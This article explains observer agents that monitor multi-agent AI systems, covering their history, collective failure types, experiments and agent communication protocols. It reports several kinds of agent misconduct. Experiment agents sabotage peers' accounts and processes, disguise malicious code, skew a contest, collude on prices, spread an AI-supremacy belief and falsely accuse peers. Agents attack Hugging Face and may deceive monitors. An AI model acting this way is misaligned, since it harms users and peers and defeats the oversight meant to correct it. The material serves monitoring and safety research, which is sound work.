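# Observer agents for multi-agent AI systems: protocols, detection and intervention

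## What an observer agent is

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly taking in its situation, choosing an action and checking the result. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with tools for editing files, searching the web or running code. Several agents that work on related tasks and send each other messages form a multi-agent system. An observer agent, or observer, is an AI agent or other program whose job is to watch the other agents in such a system and to raise alarms or intervene when the group goes wrong.

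Mistakes by agents do more harm than they used to, because agents increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Groups of agents also fail in ways that single agents do not. A collective failure is a harmful or useless outcome that arises from how agents interact, and it may not be visible in any one of them. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, online copy 2011) describes early cases in which teammates had come to follow different plans. No message signalled the change, so each agent kept acting as if the others shared its plan. The agents involved did not detect the error in any of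 the reported cases.

An invented company will serve as the example from here on. Twenty coding agents share one repository, the common store of the company's program code, and exchange 10,000 messages a day. These are worker agents, which do the task while the observer watches them. Another agent, the orchestrator, assigns them work, and the observer may also watch the orchestrator. One afternoon a worker agent changes how a shared function writes dates, because its own task needs a new format. A second agent finds that its tests now fail and changes the function back. The first agent finds the old format and changes it again. By evening the two agents have made forty changes, each with a sensible explanation, and the function is the same as it was before the first change.

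An agent's transcript records its messages, its tool calls and, where available, its written reasoning, which is the text many models produce before they answer or act. Each agent's transcript shows a series of reasonable repairs. The trace, which is the linked record of one piece of work across all the agents and tools involved, shows the function changing back and forth. An observer that reads the trace has grounds to intervene. An intervention is any act by the observer that changes the run, such as a warning to the two agents, a correction, a block on further edits, a restart, the isolation of one agent or a pause for all agents.

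The observer is separate from the orchestrator, although the orchestrator also sees much of the group's traffic. The orchestrator's job is to get the work finished, and in the example it assigned the two incompatible tasks. An observer isn't responsible for finishing the work and can check whether the orchestrator's assignments are themselves wrong.

A content filter has the narrower job of judging one model's text against a policy. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Srikumar and Nguyen cite, check a model's outputs for policy violations in real time. They would not flag the loop of forty polite messages about date formats, because none of the messages violates a policy. Someone who read the logs the next morning would easily find the loop, but only after the agents had wasted the afternoon. Anthropic monitors its own internal agents partly in this way, using an automated system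 that reviews transcripts afterwards, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). These categories overlap. An orchestrator with a rule against repeated edits does some observing, and a log reviewer that runs every five minutes is close to a slow observer.

### The loop

An observer agent repeats five steps, whatever it runs on. It collects events, builds a picture of the group of agents, judges that picture, acts, and records what it did.

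The events are messages, tool calls, file changes and sometimes the agents' reports on their own condition. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) is a specification for such reports. It lists patterns that can't be seen in any single message, such as an agent that reports itself healthy while its peers record repeated timeouts, or a task that swings between working and retrying. To spot either pattern, the observer needs the second step, which is keeping a running picture of who is working on what and who is waiting for whom. At the invented company, this picture might be little more than a table showing which agent last edited each function and the reason it gave.

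The observer compares what it sees with a standard for how the group should behave. That standard can be a fixed rule (for example, no function may change hands more than three times in an hour), a statistical norm, or a language model's interpretation of the messages. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) proposes a network of observers called Sentinel Agents, which combines language-model analysis with behavioural statistics, checks against retrieved information and a search for anomalies across agents. The observer can then respond in ways that range from notifying a human to halting the whole group. A sensible choice depends on how sure the observer is and how much harm a mistaken halt would do.

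Designers can easily neglect the last step, which is to record the intervention. Someone investigating a missed deadline needs to know if the observer stopped half the agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* provides for an append-only history that includes the source and credential of every such change. It also has observers report that they are alive. When one stops reporting, a coordinator should treat the gap as an event and respond to it, for example by confining the agents that observer watched until coverage returns.

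An observer can miss real failures or flag harmless items, and four terms are useful for measuring these errors. Recall is the share of real failures that the observer flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real. The base rate is the share of real failures among everything it reads. At the invented company, nearly all of the 10,000 daily messages are harmless, and this low base rate makes good precision hard to reach even with good recall. Poor precision can make people miss real alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen note that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss the critical ones.

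### Observers before language models

The idea dates from 1996, when Hägg proposed adding special agents, which he called sentinels, to a multi-agent system to handle its faults. *DARX*, by Marin, Bertier and Sens, describes each sentinel as responsible for one function of the system. The sentinel handles the agents that together provide that function, monitors their communications and reacts when an agent fails. *Exception Handling in Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Systems* (Cakirlar, Ekinci and Dikenelli, 2008) instead describes one sentinel for each agent. In both descriptions, Hägg separated the control of the agents from the work they did.

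Both papers also raise objections to the arrangement that still apply. Marin and colleagues point out that the sentinels themselves become bottlenecks and failure points. Cakirlar and colleagues object that a handler outside the agent cannot find the proper remedy because it lacks the agent's internal knowledge.

In *Exception Handling in Agent Systems*, Klein and Dellarocas (1999) proposed a shared service called a "coordination doctor" that would know how multi-agent systems fail, look for symptoms across the whole system and prescribe a treatment. They moved this knowledge out of the individual agents because many faults are not located in any one agent. In a circular wait, for example, several agents stall because each needs input from another in the circle. The fault can be detected only from the pattern of interactions and fixed only by changing that pattern.

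An earlier workshop version, *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the mechanism. Each agent that joins the system registers at least a rudimentary model of its normal behaviour. The service looks up the known ways that kind of behaviour fails and generates a sentinel for each, a small script that searches for one pattern. For example, an agent that depends on another's output gets sentinels for late input and input of the wrong type. When a sentinel fires, a diagnosis agent works down a tree of possible causes and questions the agents. If it suspects a circular wait, it asks each agent whose input it is waiting for. A resolution agent then fills in a ready-made repair plan. Klein and Dellarocas acknowledged that a diagnosis was a hypothesis, and that often the only way to verify it was to see whether the repair worked. Their evidence came from nearly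 a decade of work on their own systems for resolving conflicts in collaborative design and requirements work, and tests on wider agent systems were still only planned.

A later paper by the same two researchers, *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2000), covers systems whose agents come from many sources and may be buggy or malicious. One of its examples, "resource poaching", involves no fault in any agent. Long, unimportant tasks occupy every available agent, so none is free when an urgent task arrives. The detector compares the average priority of waiting tasks with that of tasks in progress, neither of which is a property of any single agent.

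The coordination doctor depended on agents that could answer its questions. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (2002; online copy 2011), Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe could not easily change the agents they monitored. Four research groups had built these agents for other purposes. Running on machines across the United States, a team of 11 to 20 of them simulated the evacuation of civilians by helicopter. In trial runs, the human operators sometimes made frantic phone calls across state lines to find out whether the system was working. Regular status reports would have told them, but 11 agents would have had to send about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run, or about 2,000 if they reported only changes of state, compared with the 100 or so they exchanged in routine work.

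Their observer, called OVERSEER, used only the 100. It monitored the messages that the agents were already sending each other and inferred which step of which plan each agent had reached. This was possible because the operator's description of the team included the full hierarchy of subteams and the full hierarchy of about 40 plans. The teamwork rules required an agent to tell the others when it learned something that ended a plan, so OVERSEER could also treat the absence of such a message as evidence that the plan was still running. In the evaluation, OVERSEER performed about as well as human experts. However, its main algorithm kept a large team in one compact model, and as a result it could not monitor the team accurately in certain states of coordination failure.

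Someone building an observer today has little of what OVERSEER relied on. Its agents wrote in KQML, a formal language in which every message opened with its type, such as "tell", and had labelled fields for sender, receiver and content. The 2026 version of *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, by Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, traces the field from such platforms, where a shared standard fixed the meaning of a message, to language models that work out the meaning from free text. A message at the invented company might read "tidied up the date thing, should be fine now", with no field to show that the sender had undone another agent's work. There is no library of plans either, because a language-model agent makes up and revises its plan as it works. The coordination doctor would have similar trouble, because it is hard to register the normal behaviour of an agent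 that can write code, search the web and send e-mail in any order. Kaminka and colleagues also assumed, reasonably for their helicopters, that the agents' messages were truthful and that the agents did not try to deceive the monitor.

A model's written reasoning gives an outside observer some of the internal knowledge that Cakirlar and colleagues found lacking. Diario TI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all depend on reading this reasoning but regard it as fragile. Some developers also deliberately make the summaries of their models' reasoning harder to follow, because a competitor could train a model on them, according to *ИИ начали защищать от ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

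### AI watchers and their critics

When agents write free text, something has to read it, and people read slowly. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the invented company's messages would need almost 28 hours to read one day's traffic. Outside investigators faced the same problem after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research and one of three auditors, said the volume of data made it impossible to understand events without AI, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* This is good evidence for using AI to read records after an incident, but weaker evidence for letting AI judge agents while they run. The main argument for that is speed, because a human who has to approve every step either delays the work or stops looking closely.

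Companies already sell tools based on this reasoning. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes one called Watcher, which the research company Apollo Research launched in February 2026. Watcher checks a coding agent's actions before they run. A quick general check covers every action and passes suspicious ones to a more specialised monitor, which can block them or ask a human to confirm them. Checking in stages also reduces computing overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving compute-intensive analysis for the small share it flags.

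Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed this year's agent incidents, doubts the whole approach. According to Cadena 3, he warns that a malicious agent may try to deceive another AI it suspects of watching it, and he sees signs of this in the July incident. He would rather rely on detailed logs of network activity and conventional tools for analysing them, and he faults both OpenAI and Anthropic for monitoring their networks too loosely. Inc. Russia reports that Avery Pennarun, head of the networking company Tailscale, sees nothing fundamentally new in the problem and thinks companies should control agents by the same principles they use to control ordinary users' network access.

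The sceptics are right about a large class of harms. A network log records that a machine contacted an address, whatever the agent wrote about it, and access control can prevent the contact altogether. If a worker agent at the invented company tried to send source code to an unknown server, a firewall rule would stop it with less computation than a language model would need, and no message, however clever, could change the rule. But neither defence would catch the date-format problem that took up an afternoon, because two authorised agents made permitted edits over ordinary connections. Srikumar and Nguyen answer a related objection, that developers should confine agents instead of monitoring them, by arguing that constraints work only against failures one can predict. They are right, but this does not show that a language model will recognise an unpredicted failure when it reads one.

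The laboratories have combined the two approaches. Diario TI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring includes probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews conversations and written reasoning, an agent that reconstructs suspicious cases and, for sensitive workloads, a cross-check against network records. A company with twenty coding agents could divide the work similarly, using permissions and network logs to cover actions it can specify in advance, and an observer to monitor what the agents do to each other's work while staying within their permissions.

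## Which collective failures to look for

A group of agents can do serious harm through actions that each look harmless. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) shows this with GovSim, a test in which language-model agents live off a shared resource. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and then the agents see each other's catches and can discuss them. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently.

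If each agent catches 10 tons, the group takes 50, the other 50 double, and the lake is full again. If each catches 12, the group takes 60, and the remaining 40 double to 80. The next catch leaves 20, which double to 40, so in the third month the lake holds less than the 60 tons the agents want. At 11 tons each, the shortage comes a month later. The stock goes from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, which is too little for the fourth month's catch of 55. The monthly drop in stock keeps doubling because each ton missing before the fish reproduce becomes two missing tons afterwards.

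The observer has to add up the catches and compare the total with half the current stock, because no limit on individual catches would separate the healthy lake from the dying one. One agent can safely take 14 tons if the other four take 9 each, since the total is still 50. A rule that flagged any catch above 13 tons would raise a false alarm about that lake and miss the five agents who empty theirs by taking 12 tons each. The limit on the total falls with the stock, so once only 80 tons are left, the group can sustainably take only 40.

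Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on fishing and two similar scenarios. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and many of the smaller models used everything up in the first month. These scores are out of date, but the explanation for them is still useful. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents that could not work out how their catches would affect the group in the long run. Survival improved significantly when the prompt supplied part of that reasoning. The added line told agents that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, according to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). An observer that searched the transcripts for greed or hostility could therefore miss the problem.

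A change of membership can also disrupt a group that was doing well. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four agents that had had time to settle on a sustainable pattern, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 8 runs in 15 to 5 in 15 (33.3%). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five runs in each of three scenarios.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

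*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts collective failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether their cooperation is desirable. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete or work independently, usually at someone else's expense.

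Their example of miscoordination comes from driving. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Both copies aimed to clear a path. Together they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each driver followed a good rule, so checking either one against its own instructions would have found no fault.

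Hammond and colleagues count the empty lake as conflict, because each agent profits from its own catch while all five would gain if they all fished less. As an example of collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt automatic pricing widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. Sellers don't have to intend to collude, since a pricing program can learn by itself that matching a rival's high price is profitable.

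An observer can't tell good cooperation from bad by watching behaviour alone. The message "Let's both stay above 12" is sensible if two agents are setting safety margins for the same machine, but it is price-fixing if they are rival sellers. So the operator has to tell the observer which agents should cooperate, and on what.

The date-format loop at the invented company looks like miscoordination because both agents work for the same company, but it also looks like conflict because each has an instruction that the other's success would defeat. The distinction matters because telling agents about each other may be enough if they share a goal, but if their instructions are incompatible, someone with authority has to change one of them.

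### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Many groups fail simply because the agents do their jobs badly. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such failures from 1,642 traces of seven popular frameworks, the software that developers use to assemble teams of agents. Six experts drew up the failure types after studying 150 of the traces. To check that different people would apply the definitions in the same way, they compared labels on 15 traces and reached an agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 then labelled traces at larger scale, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77. The large counts therefore rest mostly on the model's judgement.

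The 14 types fall into three categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists nearly all of them with short definitions and the shares that Cemri and colleagues found. Problems in the system's design make up about 44% of failures, including agents that repeat finished steps (15.7%) and agents that ignore explicit task instructions (11.8%). Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3%. The most common type in this category is an agent whose actions contradict its stated reasoning (13.2%), followed by agents that drift off the task (7.4%) and agents that continue when they should have asked a question (6.8%). The remaining 23.5% are failures of checking, in which agents stop too early, skip the check, or approve incorrect work.

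A monitor that reads one transcript at a time could catch several of the most common failure types, such as repeated steps. The types that clearly require comparing agents look rare. Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. These figures may understate the problem, because a labeller can mark information as withheld only after noticing that one agent knew something another needed, which is easy to miss in a long trace. They also don't measure how much damage each failure did.

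*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same categories to groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one group, an agent held a correct minority view but gave it up when its peers criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third group drifted to a compromise near the midpoint. This failure did not fit cleanly into any of the existing types, so an observer that can only choose from a fixed list will mislabel some failures.

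Lists built from failures also can't show how often the same patterns turn up in discussions that end well, which an operator needs to know to predict false alarms. The taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, is based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. It allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. The paper also warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

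### Failures that Anthropic produced on purpose

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments that put groups of agents, mostly copies of Claude models, into situations likely to cause trouble. One experiment closely resembles the date-format loop. Three copies of the same model had four hours to convert a program on a shared machine from Python, each into a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes for each model it tested.

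Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, killed each other's processes and disguised malicious code as a rival's work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some Mythos runs, however, one agent locked the others out before negotiating.

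A truce can also hide a failure. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. An observer that checked only for hostility would have recorded a good outcome, although two of the three users did not get what they had asked for and no person had chosen between their requests. The disguised code is a separate problem. The observer can't trust the name an agent puts on a file, so it needs login and machine records to establish who did what.

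Agents can also avoid conflict by hardly working together. Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the largest groups, agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 requests to merge their changes into the main code but completed few of them, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. All the games were bad, but an operator who tracked only merge rates would have thought the teams of newer models were cooperating well.

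The pricing experiment put three to eight agents in a market, gave them the same wholesale cost and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A monitor that read only messages could have caught the private agreement but not the later price matching, which involved no messages. Prices alone are ambiguous, because fierce competition also pushes sellers towards the same price. The observer also needs the wholesale cost to see whether the shared price stays well above it.

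Another group of agents managed jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, about one in 20,500. As in the fishery, frequent requests made sense for any one agent but ruined the system when all the agents made them.

Anthropic attributes this overload to uniformity. Agents that run on the same model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice, even when they have a huge range of options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another swarm to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned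 each other. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different developers, but the difference may be small at a company that runs twenty copies of one model on one codebase.

Two further experiments concern trust. In one, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the lies by comparing reports, but nobody had told it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

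The other experiment tested whether agents would listen to a peer who was right. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Over 400 episodes per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running the other models 17% to 36%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups had enough information but failed to pool it. The failure rate was far higher than Cemri and colleagues' 0.8% for withheld information would suggest, but Anthropic designed the task to provoke this failure.

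Telling agents to trust each other more makes them more likely to believe a liar, but telling them to trust each other less makes them more likely to ignore a lone agent with the decisive fact. The observer therefore has to look at the evidence behind a claim and at whether anyone checked it.

### How behaviour spreads

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026) describes two ways a failure in one agent can appear in others. Agents can pick up an idea or habit from each other's messages. They can also meet the same trigger in a shared environment, such as a codebase or a website, and go wrong in the same way without any contact. In the second case the message logs would show no spread, so an investigator would need a record of what each agent had read before its behaviour changed.

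In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured spread through messages. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agent that adopts it to pass it on. They had six agents work on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent began with a belief and instructions to spread it by direct message. The beliefs tested ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, another model read each agent's memory file and judged whether the agent had adopted the belief.

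Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model adopted the belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Beliefs also spread less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. Judging the transcripts directly gave noisy results, so the memory files were the better record.

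A second experiment connected agents in pairs and wiped their conversations between meetings, so an idea could survive only in files. Most agents that took up an idea wrote it into the file that loads automatically as part of their instructions. These agents passed it on in 55% of their next meetings. Agents that had saved it in some other file did so in only 17%, often because they never mentioned it. If agents pass on an idea with probability *p* at each meeting, it tends to spread exponentially once each agent meets more than 1/*p* others, which takes two meetings at 55% and six at 17%. An observer should therefore watch especially closely for changes agents make to their own standing instructions.

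Spread was also easy to reduce. Papadopoulos and colleagues made the agents almost completely immune by adding a short paragraph to their instructions warning of self-spreading ideas. The protection held even when the researchers tried to develop new messages to defeat it. Agents with a task were less susceptible than idle ones, mostly because the task distracted them from passing the idea on. In a copy the researchers built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their usual methods failed to produce an idea that kept spreading. They found several attempts to spread such ideas on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

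These are good reasons to add the warning, which takes almost no effort, but weaker reasons to stop watching for spread. The experiments used ideas that a language model had bred for the purpose, and Anderson suggests that the defence may have been easy partly because naturally arising ideas are hard to simulate. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents reasoned that they should continue an attack because their peers were doing it. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not stop an agent from copying another agent's shortcut.

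### Why failures come together

Anderson argues more broadly that failures among similar agents are correlated. When one copy of a model goes wrong, other copies in the same situation are likely to go wrong too. Suppose that each of the invented company's twenty agents has a 5% chance of making a certain bad decision. If the chances are independent, half or more of the agents will make it together about once in 90 million occasions. If the agents always decide alike, all twenty will make it on one occasion in twenty. The average is one bad decision per occasion in both cases, so testing single agents would not reveal the difference.

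Anderson argues that a large group of agents could turn harmful suddenly, even if current models don't pursue a consistent hidden goal from one situation to the next. Some developers are reassured by evidence that they don't, but he argues that a shared situation can push all of a group's members the same way at once. For the same reason, he wants monitors to run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

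The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is uneven. Anthropic's results support correlation in ordinary decisions, but agents picking the same branch name is only weak evidence of how they would behave when tempted to break a rule. For misconduct, Anderson relies mainly on the July incident, and he calls his claims about it somewhat speculative because important details were still missing when he wrote. Even so, an operator has reason to investigate when twenty agents make the same unusual choice within a few minutes, whatever the cause.

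### Agents that object to their peers

An observer would have much less to do if agents reliably reported each other's misconduct, and some agents do resist it. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on messages planted in its instructions, deleted them and warned the other agent. Agents that received the warning sometimes persuaded an affected peer to clean up its instructions too. In Anthropic's language dispute, agents that reached a truce often apologised and asked for a human to step in.

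In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) studied what agents do when a task is impossible within the rules. Each of seven programming tasks contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass, and the instructions forbade changing the tests. In one set of runs, teams of three agents shared a message board. Mixed teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, and teams of three Sol agents did so in 14 of 21. Agents usually checked a colleague's claim against the code before acting on it. Some also posted reminders to the others about what not to do.

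The mixed teams asked for human help 23 times in those 21 runs. The teams of three Sol agents asked 10 times, always about a faulty tool in a single run. The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the choice of model. With Zhang's own instructions, mixed teams that had the same restricted tools asked for help 15 times in seven runs. With a prompt that told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, they asked once. An operator who wants reports should evidently ask for them, because an agent that only stops doesn't tell anyone why.

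Most of these requests for help were about the impossible task, not a colleague's misconduct. Seven tasks are also a small sample. In the July incident, Anderson knows of no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. He suggests that the agents that found the secret message board were mostly those already looking for ways to cheat, which would make them unlikely to report it.

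An accusation can also come from the agent at fault. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had adopted a harmful belief called another agent hostile and urged others to lock it out, although it had only kept doing its job. An observer should treat an agent's report as a reason to check the records, not as sufficient grounds to isolate any agent.

### From failures to checks

Each check in the table has a yes-or-no answer, and a "yes" calls for a closer look. The numbers are starting points that operators would adjust to their own systems.

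| Failure | Observable sign | Record needed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuse of a shared resource | The total keeps rising or the stock keeps falling while each agent's share looks normal | Use by all agents, with the current stock or capacity | Did the group use more this round than the resource can replace? |
| Incompatible instructions | Agents repeatedly undo each other's work | File history, with the task behind each change | Has any function returned to an earlier version twice in one day? |
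| Escalation between agents | One agent removes another's access or stops its programs | Login, permission and process records that agents can't edit | Did an agent restrict a peer without a person's approval? |
| Working in isolation | Most changes go through, but almost nobody touches shared files | Authorship of each file and the plan for joint work | Did agents with a joint task finish without using each other's work? |
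| Price collusion | Rivals' prices match and stay well above cost | Prices, costs, and private and public messages | Have rivals charged the same price, well above cost, for three rounds? |
| Overload | Requests multiply while completed jobs do not | Request and completion logs for the whole system | Did the system accept fewer than 1 in 100 requests? |
| Trust in an unreliable peer | An agent acts on a claim that other reports contradict | Each claim with its source, and the decision that followed | Did an agent act on a claim that two other sources contradict? |
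| Unshared information | One agent holds a decisive fact that never enters the discussion | Transcripts of all members and the final decision | Did any member hold a relevant fact that the group never discussed? |
| Collapse of a minority view | An agent drops its answer after criticism alone | Messages and votes in order | Did an agent change its answer without new evidence? |
| Unchecked handover | A later agent builds on earlier work without opening or testing it | Tool calls and test results on both sides of the handover | Did the receiving agent accept the work without a check? |
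| Uniform decisions | Many agents make the same unassigned choice at about the same time | Actions with times, and the model each agent runs on | Did more than half of the agents make the same unusual choice within ten minutes? |
| Spreading ideas or habits | The same off-task text or shortcut appears in several agents' files or actions | Versions of memory and instruction files, messages, and what each agent read | Did the same off-task instruction appear in two or more agents' files? |

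## Communication protocols and the records an observer needs

An observer needs the right records to check whether a function has been reverted to an earlier version twice in one day. Its first source is the communication protocol, the set of rules that programs follow when they exchange messages. A protocol for agents can specify who sends a message, who receives it, on whose behalf it is sent, which task it concerns and what form it takes. The observer has to infer any details the protocol doesn't specify or find them elsewhere.

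In the invented company, agent A sent the message "tidied up the date thing, should be fine now". A protocol that fixed all five would have labelled it as sent from agent A to agent B, on behalf of the billing team, about task 4183, as plain text with the changed file attached. The observer could then open the file and see that A had undone B's work, without working out what "tidied up" meant.

### What each protocol carries

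The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published the message specification for FIPA-ACL, the best-known early standard, in 2002. Like KQML, the language the helicopter agents used, FIPA-ACL gives every message a type. A message can also include identifiers for its conversation and for the message it answers, so an observer could follow a thread of replies without reading the content.

FIPA-ACL defined message types by the sender's beliefs and intentions, so an agent that informs another is trying to change what the other believes. In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) repeat the usual criticism that nobody outside an agent can inspect its beliefs. Many later researchers instead defined messages by their public consequences, such as the commitments they create. If an agent promises to restore the old date format by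 noon, an observer can check at noon whether it has. The FIPA standards never reached the scale of the open web, as Petrova and colleagues recount, but checking commitments would suit today's agents well.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects agents to tools and data. A client in the agent's software sends a request to a server, which runs the tool and returns the result. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. MCP traffic shows an observer which tool an agent used, with what arguments, and what came back, but not why the agent made the call.

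The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). Previously, a client could open a session, and every later request carried the session's identifier, which an observer could use to group these calls. Each request now stands alone and should carry the client's name. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. An observer can link calls by these handles if it knows which argument contains them.

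HTTP requests must now also include the method and the tool's name in their headers. A gateway can read these without opening the message, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client's name is weaker evidence. Clients report their own names and nobody verifies them, so security decisions shouldn't rely on them, according to the glossary of Zuplo, a software vendor.

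Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025, lets one agent send a request to another. The receiving agent can turn the request into a task with an identifier and a status. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the protocol is designed to let agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. An observer that reads only A2A traffic therefore sees requests, progress and results, but no reasoning or tool calls.

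An observer also cannot always tell on whose behalf an agent acts. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *InterSAGE* that A2A does not yet standardise identities designed for agents or structured chains of delegation. If a manager instructs the orchestrator, the orchestrator instructs agent A, and A asks agent B for help, B's record of the request need not mention the manager.

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) is closer to FIPA-ACL. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, describe its typed moves, such as propose, accept, reject and counter. An observer could use these to see who had made an offer and who had conceded, but not whether the deal was good. *A2A Protocol Tech Update* (2026), a short developer post from March, lists ACP's integration into A2A, so a new observer may not need to support it separately. Other protocols share the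 initials ACP, which can confuse searches of logs or documentation. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) uses them for the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases, and they also stand for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is designed for agents that meet on the open internet. Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, divide it into three layers. The lowest layer gives agents identities that don't depend on a central authority and encrypts their messages from end to end. The middle layer lets agents negotiate which communication standard to use. The top layer lets them find each other, describe their abilities and carry out tasks. An observer on the network could log that two machines had exchanged data, but it couldn't read the encrypted messages.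 To read them, it would have to run where the agents run, and it would need to record the outcome of each negotiation to interpret the messages that followed.

### One task from request to result

Suppose the orchestrator at the invented company wants agent A to change the date format on invoices. It first reads A's Agent Card, a structured file that gives A's name, skills and addresses. The card may list several ways to connect in A's order of preference, and the orchestrator uses the first one it supports. The observer should save a copy of the card, because it is A's own description of itself and may later change.

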